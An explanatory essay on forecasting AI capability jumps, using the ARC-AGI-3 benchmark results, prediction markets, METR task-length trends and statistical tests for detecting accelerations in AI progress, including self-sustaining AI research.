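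The benchmark's designers had expected a more gradual change. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that even models that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. But once a leading model had worked out how a game behaved, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. With the harness that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This could help explain the jump, because a model that works out the rules earns credit for solving the level and for solving it efficiently at the same time.

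Training aimed at the benchmark may also have contributed. The Decoder reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains for Claude Opus 5, and names targeted training as a plausible cause. The benchmark's designers believe something similar happened with its two earlier versions. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning used the correct numbers for the colours in ARC puzzles, although they had not told it which number stood for which colour.

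GPT-6 Astra made no comparable jump on a broad measure. According to TNW, it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. ARC Prize nonetheless considers GPT-6 Astra a step change in ability. These results are compatible if the model improved greatly at exploring unfamiliar environments, an ability most other benchmarks hardly test. In that case, a forecaster who watched only a broad index would have had no warning of the jump, even on the day of the release.

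### What could have given a warning in March

One possible indicator combines scores from many benchmarks to predict a new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale with this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. An analyst who knows D and α can extend the trend in C to predict when scores will rise.

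This would have helped little with ARC-AGI-3. When every model scores close to zero, many values of D and α fit the scores about equally well. Ho and colleagues think that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. An overestimate of D makes the forecast date too late.

A better candidate is the score of existing models with extra tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has an entry dated 13 March, before the official launch, for an agent that searched its game records and wrote short programs to analyse them. It scored 50.2% on the public games. So a model available at the time could already play many of the games with help, while no model scored 1% on the official test. An analyst who treated 50% with tools as a warning would have had almost six months' notice before a model passed 50% on the standard harness.

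On the two earlier versions of ARC-AGI, programs built around language models also raised scores before a new model made a large gain. Ryan Greenblatt's program, which had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate solutions, scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024. OpenAI's o3 model made its breakthrough on that version around the end of that year. On ARC-AGI-2, Jeremy Berman's program scored 29.4% in September 2025, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% without such a program by July 2026.

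Even if the cases were independent and nobody had chosen the indicator afterwards, three successes in three cases would give a lower bound of only 0.37 on the hit rate. But the same organisation made all three benchmarks, and the indicator was chosen in hindsight. The 50% threshold would also have missed ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, since neither early score reached it.

The scores with tools were also erratic. From April to June 2026, entries for ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 5.2% to 63.1%. They reached 99% or more only in mid-July, shortly before Claude Opus 5. Developers report these scores themselves, using the public games, which may be easier than the private ones. An analyst would have to decide in advance whether to use the best score so far or the latest one, and which harnesses to count.

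False alarms are hard to measure because scores on most benchmarks rise eventually, so a warning that a score will rise is nearly always right. A better test would be to divide each benchmark's history into six-month periods and check whether the warning distinguishes periods with a jump from those without one. This would require many benchmarks, including some on which tools raised scores early but models without tools improved slowly.

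### Forecasts that people published

Some forecasters expected rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3. In mid-June 2026, the Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 15% chance that a model would do so before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. That implies a 37% chance for the second half of 2026, more than for any other half-year. The record score was then about 1.5%, so this was a better forecast than extending the trend. But the market was small, and its forecast came from its traders' judgement, so nobody can turn it into a fixed rule and test it on another benchmark.

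The traders knew about the scores with tools but disagreed about what they meant. On Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, one trader mentioned that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games with a simple harness. Another replied that those games were much easier than the private ones. The market gave OpenAI, which reached 50% first, a 32% chance, compared with 26% for Anthropic and 23% for Google. This forecast was only slightly better than giving each of the four options an equal chance.

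Another market shows that whether an event has happened can depend on how it is defined. In early May, traders in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance that a model would reach the human baseline that year at 16%. The baseline is a score of 100%, which GPT-6 Astra did not quite reach on either harness. Yet ARC Prize says the model surpassed the human baseline in efficiency, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A forecaster could therefore claim either success or failure unless she had chosen one of these standards beforehand.

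### Has progress already sped up?

A change in the pace of progress is harder to detect than a jump, because the analyst has to compare two trends. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The doubling times that METR published for this measure in January 2026 depended strongly on the starting year.

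| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 294 times |

If AI models can do one-hour tasks today, models in two years would do 13-hour tasks on the slowest trend and tasks of almost 300 hours on the fastest. The shortest trend is the most recent but relies on the fewest models, and METR has since lowered some of its recent estimates by up to 20%.

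Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their combined measure, which covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' scores and estimated from the data that the lines met in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. They had set a threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration, so this change narrowly missed it.

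An earlier analysis by METR also found a possible acceleration in 2024, from a doubling time of seven months to four. This agreement makes it less likely that the change is a quirk of one set of tests. But both analyses depend on many of the same models, so the agreement isn't independent evidence of a lasting change.

### Why the break date needs a stricter test

Suppose an analyst suspects, before looking at the scores, that the pace of progress changed in April 2024, perhaps because of a new training method. She can compare the slopes before and after that month with an ordinary significance test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. If she instead tries every month and keeps the one with the largest change, the chance of a false alarm is well above 5%, as it is when analysts screen many predictors and keep the best one.

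Economists use stricter thresholds for this purpose. If the break can fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the record, a change in one coefficient of a standard regression must be about three standard errors instead of two. The threshold is different for trends. An analyst can find it by simulating many records with no break, searching each for its best break date, and seeing how large a change the search typically finds.

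In simulations, Ho and colleagues generated artificial benchmark scores from models whose progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, then checked how soon their method detected the change. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

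The false alarms are a serious problem. In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a real doubling of the pace has a 10% chance of occurring in some period, and the method always detects it. Then the share of alarms that are right is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.38 × 0.90) = 23%

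Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to prompt further investigation. Their result for April 2024 is consistent with a real acceleration, but in their simulations chance alone could easily produce a change that large.

Ho and colleagues connect the faster progress with reasoning models, which is the usual explanation. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024, about five months after the estimated break. Reasoning models may still be the cause, since the break date is uncertain, but the fit does not confirm it.

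The faster pace mattered surprisingly little for forecasts one year ahead. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, choosing that date because reasoning models were about to appear. The hindcast was only slightly too low over the following year. Over longer periods the choice of trend matters much more. Ho and colleagues convert their measure into METR's task lengths with

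task length = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Over three years, the slopes from before and after April 2024 give values of C that differ by 1.01. The corresponding task lengths differ by a factor of exp(3.69 × 1.01), or about 42.

The conversion has an R² of 0.85 on models that Ho and colleagues left out when fitting it. They chose those models at random rather than by date, so they tested how well the conversion fills gaps among existing models, not how well it works for future ones. They also tried single benchmarks in place of the combined measure. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, gave an R² of 0.97, but from only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified gave a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than predicting the average for every model.

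*Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes a way to detect growth that is faster than exponential, which is even harder to measure. The method estimates the rate of change from benchmarks with at least five years of data, but few benchmarks remain useful for that long. It also magnifies errors, because testing whether a growth rate is increasing requires comparing one change with the next. If each reading has an independent error of size s, the difference between two readings has an error of about 1.4s, and the difference between two successive differences has an error of about 2.4s. Percentage scores can also mislead, because a score that follows an S-shaped curve always accelerates as it leaves zero.

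### Acceleration that sustains itself

Some researchers expect a different kind of speed-up, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then speed up the research further. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described this in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In it, AI assistants are already speeding up the leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026.

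*ARC-AGI-3* was more sceptical in spring 2026, arguing that reasoning models could automate work only where they had enough knowledge of the field and exact feedback on their answers. Coding meets both conditions, but the paper described machines that produce fundamentally new ideas as well out of reach. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of work limits AI research. Automation could speed up the whole process if the main limit is writing code and running experiments, but people would remain the bottleneck if it is deciding what to try.

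If AI begins to speed up AI research, the early stages would be hard to interpret. Suppose a first improvement makes research 10% faster, and the better systems that result add further gains, each g times the one before. If g is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and they approach a total of 20. If g is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, and they keep growing. An analyst would need to observe several rounds to tell the two cases apart, because the changes in the second round are small compared with the noise in most measures of progress.

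Detecting an acceleration would also not show what caused it. Progress could speed up because companies spent more on computing power or because people found a better training method. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of computing power from that of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how efficiently developers use that power. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year, but the range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast, the central estimate would rise to about 34-fold, which is still within that range. Some of the uncertainty affects earlier and later years alike, so a change may be easier to detect than the range suggests.

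No one has observed a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research, so there are no past cases on which to measure an indicator's hit rate or lead time. Simulations can show whether a method would detect an acceleration, but the result applies to a real one only if the simulation resembles it, as with simulated collapses of the Atlantic circulation.

False alarms are easier to measure because an analyst can run a frozen rule on past years in which research did not become self-sustaining. The years 2019 to 2025 would provide seven yearly tests. Even with no false alarms, the upper limit on the rate would be 35% a year, and the years are not fully independent. The speed-up of 2024 would be an especially useful negative case, because the arrival of reasoning models should not trigger a rule meant to detect automated research.

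Forecasters can also be scored on the intermediate steps if they publish dated forecasts of them. Believers in rapid acceleration and sceptics could both forecast how much of a company's research AI will do by a certain month and how much faster the combined ability measure will then rise. *AI 2027*'s claim of 50% faster progress is harder to score, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. A company could estimate this by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without AI help, but faster projects would not necessarily mean faster progress overall.

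Forecasts of the later stages may take a long time to test. In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected the first superintelligent AI to arrive 28 months after a weak form of general AI, with a central range of 8 to 117 months. That interval begins only when the weaker system arrives, which they expected in September 2027. In July they had expected that system almost a year later, in August 2028. Such a large revision in three months suggests that events surprised them, but which date was closer won't be known until the outcome is.
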